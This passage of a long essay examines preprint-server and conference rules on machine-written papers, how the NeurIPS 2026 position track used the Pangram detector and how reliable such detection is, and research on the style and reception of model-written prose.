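The more serious limitation is that Elazar and Antoniak could study only papers that arXiv had posted. They asked for data on rejected submissions and didn't get it. If moderators were already rejecting thousands of worthless reviews, the restriction could have saved them a great deal of work without much effect on what readers saw. The study shows that reviews were a minor source of the machine text that reached readers, but it can't show how much of the moderators' time reviews took.

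arXiv's restriction on reviews and position papers affects Computers and Society most. They made up 49.2% of papers in that section, compared with 15.8% in Artificial Intelligence, 5.7% in Machine Learning and 2.4% in Computer Vision. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* therefore warns that Computers and Society could lose half its papers. That is the worst case, because authors can still post these papers once a journal or conference has accepted them. But a paper about how to govern this year's models may be out of date by the time it gets through peer review.

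The same applies to conceptual alignment research. An essay on how a future model might deceive its developers, or a proposed research agenda, could easily count as a position paper. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential agenda from 2016, went up on arXiv without prior acceptance anywhere and might have had to wait under the current rule. The rule hardly affects experimental alignment papers. The Alignment Forum is still open to conceptual essays, so the rule probably pushes them further towards forums, where academics outside the field are less likely to find them.

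### What newcomers and independent researchers pay

Many alignment researchers work outside universities, and some have never published at a major conference. The cap of two papers a month will rarely affect them, since few people working alone finish that many. The endorsement requirement and ICLR's limit for newcomers are more of an obstacle.

ICLR's organisers supported the new limit with figures from the 2026 conference. About 20% of submissions had no author serving as a reviewer. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these, and reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by authors on the programme committee. About 40% of the submissions without a reviewing author came from people who had submitted more than one such paper, so the limit would have affected roughly 8% of all submissions.

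These figures show that the group contains more weak papers than average. The organisers also say that many of its papers were excellent, but the limit applies to those too. An independent researcher with two good papers has to hold one back, even though an established author can submit 20 mediocre ones. The organisers acknowledge that the limit hurts junior researchers with a backlog of good work and established people from other fields, who in alignment might be philosophers or economists.

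The newcomer can avoid the limit by adding a qualified co-author. Everyone benefits if that person has helped with the research, but the organisers admit that the rule also tempts senior researchers to offer their names to papers they had no part in. More papers would then list authors who couldn't answer for the content, even though the conference relies on authors to do so.

arXiv's endorsement rule similarly favours people with contacts. A researcher in a mentorship programme can probably ask her mentor to endorse her. Somebody working alone in a city without an alignment group has to write to strangers, who now receive plenty of messages from people with machine-written theories. Asking a stranger to read a paper and vouch for its author isn't unreasonable, but it is a bigger obstacle than a university email address was, at least for people who had one.

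### Can anyone enforce this at scale?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed arXiv's attempt to discourage careless AI use but doubted that the one-year ban would work. According to Times Higher Education, he cited an estimate that authors will post thousands of manuscripts with invented references on arXiv every year. Staff have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, authors may decide that the risk is small enough to ignore. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin was more positive, because academia has many rules but few ways to enforce them. She thought this one would mainly affect paper mills.

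ICML has shown that a large conference can punish hundreds of people at once. In 2026 it desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because people reviewing on behalf of those papers had broken rules on AI use in reviewing. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* explains that the 506 reviewers had explicitly agreed to these rules. Some reviewers were not allowed to use models at all, and a violation of that rule is much simpler to judge than whether an author who was allowed to use a model checked its output. A conference also has a deadline and a fixed set of submissions, while arXiv receives over a thousand new papers a day.

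Software can help with part of this work. arXiv already uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report others. A program can also check whether a reference exists. But authors can run the same check before they submit, and then a clean bibliography will no longer be evidence that anyone read the paper. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible tools. Testing them and putting them into use is harder, because they soon become outdated as AI changes and authors adapt.

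Avasthi would rather have authors provide positive evidence of their work by linking their claims to data, code, version histories and records of what AI tools had done. arXiv would process those papers faster. This would suit experimental alignment research, where the files exist anyway and are tedious to fake. It offers little to someone who has written a conceptual argument and has only notes as evidence.

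Until something like this exists, the penalties will probably have the most influence on people who were already fairly careful. Losing access to arXiv for a year would seriously hurt an alignment researcher who publishes under her own name in a small field, while a paper mill can submit its next paper under another name.

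## Can machine-written text be recognised?

Labels and bans on machine-written text only work if somebody can recognise it. LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score too high on detection software, and the EA Forum sets its labels by such scores. Opponents of machine drafting also warn authors that attentive readers will notice it. If software and readers miss a lot of machine text, the rules mostly burden authors who follow them voluntarily. People who wrote every word themselves are penalised if their text is mistaken for a model's.

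The organisers of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track have described in detail how they used a detector on research writing. Position papers are a fair stand-in for conceptual alignment essays.

### The rule for position papers

The main NeurIPS track lets authors write with any tool. The position paper track required papers to be "substantially written by human authors", with AI used only for copy-editing or similarly peripheral changes to the text. Authors could still use AI in the research behind the paper. When submitting, they had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule.

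NeurIPS (2026) gives the track chairs' reasons. They think machine-written prose is slick but may depart from what the authors meant, so anyone who submits it leaves the checking to reviewers. They also find it unclear who deserves credit for the text, even when it is sound. The chairs accept that an author could verify every line and use the model only to rephrase her ideas, but reviewers can't distinguish her from an author who did neither. The chairs didn't want to rely on authors' declarations, because so many submissions seemed to break the rule.

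### How Pangram scores a paper

Pangram is a neural network that its makers trained to classify text. Pangram (2026) describes the January version as giving each passage a number between 0 and 1 and one of four labels, which run from human-written through two grades of AI assistance to AI-generated. The chairs used a slightly later version, which works in three steps:

1. It splits the paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words.
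2. It estimates the probability that each passage contains machine text, and flags the passage if the probability is above 0.75.
3. It reports the percentage of passages it has flagged. This is the paper's AI score.

A 6,000-word paper has about 20 passages, so if Pangram flags 17 of them, the score is 85%. A flagged passage counts in full even if the author wrote some of its sentences, so this score doesn't mean that a model wrote 85% of the words. A paper can score 100% and still contain human writing on every page.

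Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and ran the same scan on other collections of papers.

| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
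| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The chairs give the 2026 total as 969 in some places and 971 in others. The 2022 FAccT papers are a control because they predate ChatGPT. The 2025 FAccT papers are a less useful comparison because FAccT had accepted them, while the NeurIPS rows also include submissions that reviewers would later reject. Scores also rose sharply in the NeurIPS datasets track. Position papers still scored much higher, perhaps because a model can write an argument without running experiments. Some authors may also have assumed that the main track's looser rule applied to them, despite a warning in the policy that it didn't.

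With long passages, a few machine-written sentences could be enough to get 300 words flagged, so the chairs tried passages of about 100 and about 50 words. To see how shorter passages affected detection, they also scanned ten position papers written by ChatGPT. With the default passages, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word passages, they averaged 91%, and seven scored at least 90%. With 50-word passages, they averaged 62%, and none reached 90%. The low scores at 50 words are unsurprising because Pangram's January version needed at least 75 words of input.

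The chairs settled on 100 words, and the share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The 30% of submissions that no longer scored that high may not all have complied, because three of the ten papers that ChatGPT wrote from start to finish also fell below 90% on this setting.

Changing where a passage begins and ends can even reverse a detector's verdict. Somebody accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a section of about 300 words, and Pangram classed the section as 100% machine-written. But deBoer (2026) reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that it classed the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human. When he cut the section into smaller pieces, it classed those as human too. These verdicts contradict each other, whoever wrote the section. A reader who pastes one suspicious paragraph into a detector therefore has much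 weaker evidence than someone who scans a whole paper.

### Which uses the chairs tested and which papers they rejected

The chairs also wanted to know whether Pangram would flag uses that their rule allowed. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 work on the passages in twelve ways.

| Under the rule | What the chairs tested |
|---|---|
| Clearly allowed | Proofreading; light copy-editing |
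| Borderline | Heavy line editing; reorganising the argument; alternating human and AI revisions; translation |
| Clearly forbidden | Writing from a one-sentence plan; changing the claims or reasoning; writing an original passage; light human editing of an AI passage |
| Diagnostic | Adding leftover chatbot phrases; having the model complete between 5% and 95% of the passage |

Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses. It flagged none of the permissible ones, apparently including the borderline group, even where the wording had changed substantially. It never flagged a passage when the model had supplied 20% or less of it.

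The chairs then rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, normally without appeal:

- They rejected 77 for scoring at least 90%.
- Another 79 scored at least 80% and had something else against them. Either an author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them above that threshold, or one of the authors had another desk rejection.
- The last 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had declared that they used no AI or had declared nothing.

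Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% without such evidence. Their authors had until 15 June 2026 to prove they had complied. In all, the chairs acted against nearly a third of submissions. A careful author whose paper scored 85% could lose her right to appeal because of a co-author's other paper, which is weak evidence of how she wrote this one.

Authors who appealed had to share the paper's version history and mark in it a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The appeal is mostly about who supplied the content, whereas the rule is about who wrote the words, so an author whose model had reworded every sentence might win an appeal despite breaking the rule as written.

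NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published how many authors appealed or how many succeeded. That is unfortunate, because the version histories would have been a much better check on the detector than any test the chairs ran.

### How many of the flagged papers could be mistakes?

The chairs cite internal and external audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one paper if people had written all 969 papers. It gave 273 papers a score of 100%, which is too many to be random errors.

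The same error rate would be more worrying at a venue with few machine-written papers. If a model wrote 10 papers in 1,000 and the detector caught them all, it would also flag about one human-written paper, so one accusation in eleven would be false. Among the NeurIPS papers that scored 100%, fewer than one in 270 would be falsely accused.

How far to trust the 0.1% depends on the tests behind it. When a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true error rate *p* could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

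(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For the 159 FAccT papers from 2022, *p* comes to 1.9%, which would mean up to 18 human papers among the NeurIPS submissions. Larger tests give lower limits. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version, Pangram 4.1, on 9,687 English texts they were confident people had written. It flagged none, so the limit is about 0.03%. One member of the team works for Pangram. The company's own figure for version 4 is 0.0041% (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 4 Technical Report*).

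BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on a study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, also reports near-zero error rates for Pangram. But it found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text, so these low error rates don't carry over to whatever free tool a reader might use.

Pangram warns that version 3.3 of its detector is more prone to false positives on bullet points, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations. This matters for theoretical alignment papers, which can be dense with equations, and for the many forum posts that are mostly lists. The NeurIPS chairs don't say whether they removed reference lists before scanning, but the 2022 FAccT papers also had reference lists and none of them scored 50% or more.

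All of these rates measure how often a detector mistakes human text for machine text, but the chairs were punishing the use of AI beyond copy-editing. A detector could correctly flag machine wording in a paper that a model had polished within the rule. The only evidence on how often this happens is the test with ten passages. For *n* = 10, the formula gives a limit of 26%, so for any one permitted use the result is consistent with a detector that flags a quarter of such passages. Pooling the six allowed and borderline uses gives 60 passages and a limit of about 5%, but these are versions of the same ten originals, so the true limit is somewhere between 5% and 26%.

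A 26% error rate for passages would not mean that 26% of compliant papers were at risk of rejection, because most of the rejected papers had at least 80% of their passages flagged. If errors fell at random, a compliant paper would almost never reach that level. But errors probably cluster within papers, because an author tends to use the same model in the same way throughout. The chairs also tested only GPT-5.5, and another model asked to copy-edit might change more. Only the version histories could settle whether the rejected papers broke the rule, but the high thresholds make it likely that most of them did.

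### Text that is only partly a model's

Detection studies use different definitions of AI-generated text. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) set out seven. Under the most common one, a document is AI-generated if the share of its words produced by a model reaches some threshold, which often goes unstated. An essay with 30% of its words written by a model would count as AI-generated at a threshold of 20% but as human-written at 50%. Under another definition, a sentence counts as AI-generated only if the author's request to the model broke the applicable policy.

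The NeurIPS rule is closest to that last definition, since it allows copy-editing and forbids drafting. But a detector can only estimate from the finished text what the author asked the model to do, and heavy copy-editing can produce much the same wording as light drafting.

Dycke and colleagues tested detectors on realistic mixtures of human and machine writing. They had 99 people write more than 350 short texts in an editor that logged every change and every prompt. The detectors often did well only under particular definitions of machine-written text. Most of the texts were essays of about 400 words, though two sessions covered scientific writing.

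Desai and colleagues had the same problem with one of their test collections, which counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only above a certain amount of editing. Desai and colleagues left Pangram out of that comparison because it would have lost points for using a different definition.

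Studies also differ in how they count verdicts that fall between human and machine. Desai and colleagues count text that Pangram labels AI-assisted as half machine text. Epoch AI, which tests detectors on passages that are wholly human or wholly machine-written, counts a "Mixed" verdict on a machine passage as a miss. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* treats even "Possibly AI" as machine-generated. Two studies could therefore run the same detector on the same papers and report quite different shares of machine-written text.

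Some LessWrong readers care more about who came up with an argument than about who phrased it. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models to judge both, and GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified the source of the ideas 90% of the time across their test collections. The difficult case is when a person writes up a model's ideas in her own words. In a smaller sample of such texts, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 98% and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. Those texts were stories, so it is too early to expect this to work on research posts.

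### Can readers tell?

Many experienced readers are sure they can recognise machine-written text. Munger (2026), a journal editor, describes in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* being asked to review three papers in two months that he believes were largely or substantially machine-written. He explains how he knows with "I can tell." The authors had disclosed either nothing or, in his view, too little. He may be right about all three, but he can't say how many other machine-written papers he took for human work.

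In controlled tests, most people do no better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-introductions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, of GPT-3 text, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) gathered 2,318 judgments of news texts by six families of models and also found that readers couldn't tell them from human writing. Familiarity with fake news helped somewhat, and readers got worse as they tired.

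People who often use models for writing are much better at recognising machine-written text than people who rarely do. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to judge whether nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words were machine-written. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four readers who seldom or never used models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used models for writing caught 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

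Forum readers don't have five experts to vote on each post. Individually, the five experts caught an average of 87% of machine-written articles over the whole study and wrongly flagged 5.6% of human-written ones. A reader with the same skill would wrongly suspect about one human-written post in eighteen.

Russell and colleagues also tried to make detection harder. Paraphrasing the machine articles made almost no difference. When they switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one expert caught fewer machine articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones, because that expert relied on a list of suspicious words that didn't fit Claude. With OpenAI's newer o1-pro, another expert's detection rate fell to 17%, because that expert took informality as a sign of a human author. Prompting o1-pro to sound more human reduced that expert's rate to zero. The experts' majority vote still caught all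 of those articles, but the automatic detectors did worse, with GPTZero's rate falling from 77% to 47% and that of Pangram's standard version from 100% to 90%.

These models date from 2024, and readers may be better or worse at recognising text from the models of late 2026. Machine-written text evidently still differs from human writing in detectable ways, since Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97% of fully machine-written texts. General-purpose models have also become much better at the task. GPT-4o, released in 2024, identified the writer correctly 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

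Alignment researchers use models constantly, so they probably resemble the experts in Russell and colleagues' study more than the average reader. However, Russell and colleagues make no claims about scientific papers, and their machine-written articles came from prompts containing little more than a headline. A post that a model drafted from a researcher's own notes, and that she then edited, should be harder to recognise. Less experienced readers can also mistake human-written technical prose for a model's, since those in the study took uncommon words and a neutral tone as signs of machine writing.

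### The machine text nobody notices

A LessWrong commenter explained why readers' experience can't show whether they can recognise machine-written text. Readers who expect machine prose to be bad notice the bad examples and mistake the good ones for human writing, so the good ones don't change their minds. If a person writes with the tics of machine prose, these readers think they have correctly identified another machine-written text. The commenter compared them to listeners who were certain they could hear the difference between MP3s and uncompressed music. Those listeners could hear it when the MP3 was poor, and when they couldn't, they assumed the file was uncompressed.

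Suppose a reader comes across 100 machine-drafted posts and recognises 40, all of them dull. As far as she knows, she has recognised every one, and every one was dull. She would have the same impression if she had recognised 90. Only a test in which somebody else knows which posts were machine-drafted can show how many she misses.

The writer the commenter was answering largely accepted this, but replied that they keep seeing poor machine prose whose authors don't notice anything wrong with it, and that if someone manages to fool them with good prose, both sides win. The first point is a good reason for most authors to be careful, even if much good machine prose goes unnoticed. But both sides win only in terms of prose quality. A post containing a reaction that the model invented still misleads the reader, and does so more thoroughly because it is well written.

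Detection on alignment forums has failed in at least a few confirmed cases, including four posts by Neel Nanda that LessWrong's detector scored at zero. These cases are too few to show how often this happens. Forums could measure that by asking authors for saved drafts of known origin and mixing them, unlabelled, into what moderators review.

Developers can partly measure how much machine-written text a detector misses by testing it on texts whose origin they know. But when a conference runs the detector on real submissions, it can't tell which machine-written texts were missed. With 100-word passages, nearly 38% of the NeurIPS position papers scored below 50%, and nobody knows how many of those contain pages of machine-written text that their authors had reworked.

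### Writers working in a second language

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. This finding is still the best-known reason not to punish anyone because of a detector's result.

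Current detectors appear to be much better. Pangram's developer says that version 3.3 makes fewer mistakes on non-native English than its predecessor, and that version 4 flagged none of 25,996 student essays, including those by students still learning English. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) distrusts that result, arguing that perfect scores usually point to a flaw in the test, such as test essays that were also in the training data. She also objects that the company reports false positives in one case study and false negatives in another, since a detector can get either number to zero by giving every text the same verdict.

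Bender is right to ask about the training data, but finding no false positives in 25,996 essays isn't in itself suspicious. At the company's stated rate of 0.0041%, a sample of that size would produce about one false positive on average, and none about a third of the time. A bigger limitation for researchers is that the test used school essays rather than technical papers.

Bender was writing after a critic accused the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African writing of using a model, and she sees such accusations as part of a longer history of racism towards Black authors. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, responds to the related claim that detectors mistake careful African English for a model's. He cites another blogger's test of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, but the share of the *Review*'s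 articles that it flagged rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. By the formula above, zero flags in 150 articles is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 2%, which is far below the 2023 figures but still too high for automatic punishment.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* probably has the most relevant test for alignment researchers. In it, Pangram flagged none of the computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022 as machine-written. Many of their authors were presumably writing in a second language, although the study doesn't report results for them separately.

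Translation is now more likely to cause problems with detectors than writing in English as a second language. Pangram reports that version 3.3 produces slightly more false positives than before on human text put through Google Translate. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false positive figures because they suspected that some involved machine translation. The NeurIPS chairs classed translation as borderline permissible, and their detector apparently flagged none of the ten translated passages. A researcher who writes in Portuguese and has a model translate the paper should keep the Portuguese draft with its version history, because the NeurIPS chairs asked for that kind of evidence.

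## Is machine-written research prose worse to read?

Readers who recognise machine prose mostly complain about it. An editor who works with LessWrong authors finds it a slog to read, with too much framing, bold and italic type that looks desperate, and lists with a few pointless items. EA Forum moderators keep seeing posts that pad out a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, and a commenter on their policy calls AI writing "samey and boring".

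An invented example shows what they mean. A researcher has trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and writes:

> We trained a probe to tell when a model is lying. It was right 91% of the time on role-play prompts but only 58% of the time when the model had something to gain from lying, and guessing would have scored 50%. I think the probe mostly learned to recognise role-play.

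She asks a model to turn this into the opening of a post, and it writes:

> Detecting deception is one of the most important problems in AI safety. In this post, we take a meaningful step towards addressing it. Our probe doesn't just flag lies; it offers a window into how models represent honesty. Three key insights emerge:
>
> - **Strong performance:** The probe achieves 91% accuracy on role-play prompts.
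> - **Limited generalization:** Accuracy drops to 58% in higher-stakes settings, underscoring the nuanced nature of deception.
> - **Future directions:** These findings highlight the need for more robust approaches.
>
> This is not a failure of probing, but an invitation to understand it more deeply.

The second version is nearly twice as long but gives the reader less information. Its first two sentences would fit any post about deception, and the last item in its list contains no finding. Twice, it includes a denial of something nobody had suggested, followed by a grander claim. "Window", "nuanced" and "robust" sound meaningful, but it is hard to think of a result that would contradict them. This version also omits that guessing scores 50% and what the researcher suspects went wrong, though those omissions are a loss of meaning as much as of style.

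A LessWrong author who defends machine drafting made fun of models' habit of padding lists to three items by naming two of their strengths and adding "third statement to make this sentence sound better". The author would still let a model write introductions and conclusions, arguing that they are more about craft than ideas. Another user replied that you shouldn't write an introduction if it has no content, and that they put the most effort into introductions because many readers get no further.

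### What researchers have counted

The phrase "underscoring the nuanced nature of deception" is a present participial clause, and models use such clauses far more than people do. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, 500-word passages of human text, had them write the next 500 words, and compared the results with human writing on 66 features of grammar and style. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models trained to follow instructions used these clauses two to five times as often as people, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "generalization") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used a few words, such as "palpable", at more than 100 times the human rate. A simple classifier correctly identified whether a text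 came from a person or from a particular one of the six models 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also found many nouns, nominalizations and adjectives, and describes ChatGPT's style as highly informationally dense. Density in this sense is a matter of grammar, so machine prose can be dense and slow to read but still padded. For example, "the nuanced nature of deception" counts as dense because it fits two nouns and an adjective into five words, but a reader learns nothing from it.

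Machine-written prose is also less personal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote alone. Even when the researchers requested only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, whereas people revising a text rarely changed any part of speech by more than 5%. Pronouns include "it" and "they" as well as "I", so the figures don't show how much first-person writing disappeared, but the researchers read the texts as moving away from personal experience. This matters more for forum authors who rely on "I think" and "I was surprised" than for someone writing a methods section.

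The opening of the invented post also uses "one of the most", a habit of machine-written text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found the phrase 2,787 times in its larger collection of machine text and 870 times in the human one. These are raw counts, so they also depend on how much text each collection contains. More broadly, the paper found that people use a larger vocabulary and vary their phrases more.

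None of this work is specifically about research papers, but Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, studied papers in natural language processing, a field close to much alignment research. They compared about 20,000 papers from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used, and compared the results with the originals. The later papers and the GPT-3.5 versions both had longer words and a less varied vocabulary. Authors also wrote "utilize" more and "use" less.

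A set of 24 stylistic features accounted for 29% of the variation between the original and improved passages, but only 5.6% of the variation between the two periods. So GPT-3.5 changed the style of the passages it edited a good deal, but the average paragraph published in 2024 still read much like one from 2021. Authors use models far more now than they did in 2024.

### Can anyone score "slop"?

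"Slop" is the usual insult for bad machine text, and people use it as if everyone agreed on its meaning. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define it. The researchers reduced the answers to seven problems: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence, and an unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then marked these problems in news articles and in short answers to search queries. The machine-written articles came from GPT-4o, o1-pro and a Claude model of the time.

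The editors often disliked the same passages. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with passages another highlighted. All three, for instance, marked as irrelevant a digression about Roman physicians treating injured gladiators. But they could not agree on which texts were slop overall. Pairs of editors scored between −0.12 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Shaib and colleagues warn that this measure gives lower scores when a label is uncommon, and the editors labeled only about a third of the texts as slop. A measure designed for such cases gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still poor.

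An author therefore learns more from a reader who points to a specific sentence than from one who calls the whole post slop. The texts that editors called slop had more highlighted passages, and the strongest signs were irrelevance, low information density and tone. In the short answers, factual and structural problems mattered most. Readers of research posts might have different priorities again, but Shaib and colleagues didn't study research posts.

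They also found problems in articles written by people, which they note can read as slop too. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini were given the same guide as the editors but labeled only 3% to 8% of texts as slop, and their labels agreed with the editors' about as often as chance would predict. Newer models may do better, but an author shouldn't assume that a model will detect the padding it has added.

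### Sameness across authors

The EA Forum commenter who found AI writing samey wanted a public space with quirkiness and strong voices. Readers can't tell from a single post whether a forum is losing those qualities.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that online texts varied less in linguistic complexity after ChatGPT's launch. The variation dropped sharply at first, then kept shrinking as people used models more. Other changes online in those years could also have contributed, so the paper's experiment is better evidence of the models' effect. When several models polished or rephrased texts that people had written, the texts kept their meaning but became more alike in style.

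Giving the model samples of your own writing, as Nanda does, may not fully solve this. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models imitate individual authors' reviews. On a map that placed similar texts close together, each model's imitations formed their own cluster, although some models managed a wider range of styles than others. The map shows that a model leaves a recognisable trace on its imitations, but not how strong the trace is, because maps of this kind tend to exaggerate the gaps between groups. Nanda's dictated drafts probably weaken the trace.

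Authors deciding whether to use a model have little reason to worry about posts sounding alike. Having Claude polish one post may well improve it, but if 50 researchers do this, a regular reader gets 50 posts in Claude's voice. One LessWrong commenter, who likes the prose of another model, Kimi K2.5, much better than Claude's, suggested that readers spend time with an unfamiliar model and note whether they come to dislike habits they hadn't noticed at first. If they do, they may dislike Claude's prose partly because they have read so much of it.

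### What readers prefer when they don't know the source

The commenters who call machine prose a slog usually know or suspect that a model wrote it. Another LessWrong user objected that this knowledge very likely affects their opinion, and that only blind tests would be useful evidence.

Miletić and Falk ran a blind comparison with 20 NLP researchers. Each saw pairs of passages, one from a published paper and the other GPT-3.5's revision of it. Two researchers judged each of 200 pairs on a scale from −2 to 2, with 0 for no preference. They favoured the machine version by 0.44 points for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, and only 0.12 for authenticity. The difference for trustworthiness was small enough to be chance. The preference for clarity was 0.38 standard deviations. If the clarity ratings followed a bell curve, about 65% would have favoured the machine version.

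So researchers in a neighbouring field, reading unlabelled passages from their own literature, mildly preferred the work of a model that is now several generations old. Five of them gave interviews afterwards and were generally negative about machine writing, which suggests that opinions about it and reactions to it can come apart. (Those five may have been among the raters who preferred the human passages.)

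The test favored the model in a few ways. Miletić and Falk picked the pairs by hand from the 300 in which the two versions differed most, and dropped passages with leftover chatbot phrases. Many of their prompts asked for clearer text. More importantly, the model was rewriting a paragraph that an author had already thought through, so it had little opportunity to pad. The test is good evidence about heavy editing of single paragraphs, but it doesn't show how readers would react to a whole post that a model expanded from notes, which is what the EA Forum's moderators complained about, or to reading twenty such posts in a week.

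Forum votes are another blind test, though a poor one. In 2025, a LessWrong user asked moderators about a comment written by Claude. Readers clearly favoured it over an unaided one, while the moderator, who knew how it had been written, preferred the unaided one. Moderators also see the worst examples. When someone asked a moderator to accept that models write well if given enough material, the moderator replied that moderating LessWrong meant reading slop all the time and asked for an example. The person who had made the claim offered one of their own posts.

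### Complex prose and weak papers

Human research prose was hard to read long before ChatGPT, and reviewers seem to have rewarded it. The evidence comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models have affected scientific writing. It analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

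To find model users, Kusumegi and colleagues compared word frequencies much as Liang and colleagues did, using GPT-3.5's rewrites of abstracts from before 2023 as the machine text. They counted an abstract as assisted if its words were close enough to those rewrites, and counted its author as a model user from that paper on. They then compared each user's output before and after that point with that of similar authors whose abstracts showed no signs of a model. They left out core AI fields so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the comparison.

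Language model users went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89%, and smaller for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, at 24% to 46%. This fits the idea that models help most with writing in a second language. But researchers about to have a productive year also have more papers in which model use could be detected, so the timing may exaggerate the effect. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown that models caused the increase.

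They measured complexity with the Flesch reading ease score, a standard formula from 1948 in which a lower score means harder text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Changing "use" to "utilize" in a 20-word sentence adds two syllables, or 0.1 per word, and lowers the sentence's score by about 8.5 points. The formula lowers the score for long words even when they are necessary. By this narrow measure, assisted abstracts were harder to read on all three servers. Part of that difference may come from how assisted abstracts were identified, since people who like long words are more likely to have their writing mistaken for a model's.

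For papers posted from 2023 on, Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether a journal or conference had published them by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among unassisted papers but a lower chance among assisted ones. The same reversal appeared when the team counted syllables per word, participial clauses or promotional language instead. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. The ICLR result is the most relevant to alignment researchers, because many of them submit there.

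Like Mills, Kusumegi and colleagues argue that polished prose stopped being a sign of good work once models could supply it for weak work too. That doesn't quite explain why complex prose would become a sign of weak work, because if every assisted paper had equally elaborate prose, reviewers could learn nothing from it. A likely reason is that complexity in assisted papers partly depends on how much of the text a model wrote. An author with a strong result might have a model fix two sentences, while one with little to report has it write the whole abstract. The second author's abstract will have longer words and the paper will be weaker, even if no reviewer minded the prose.

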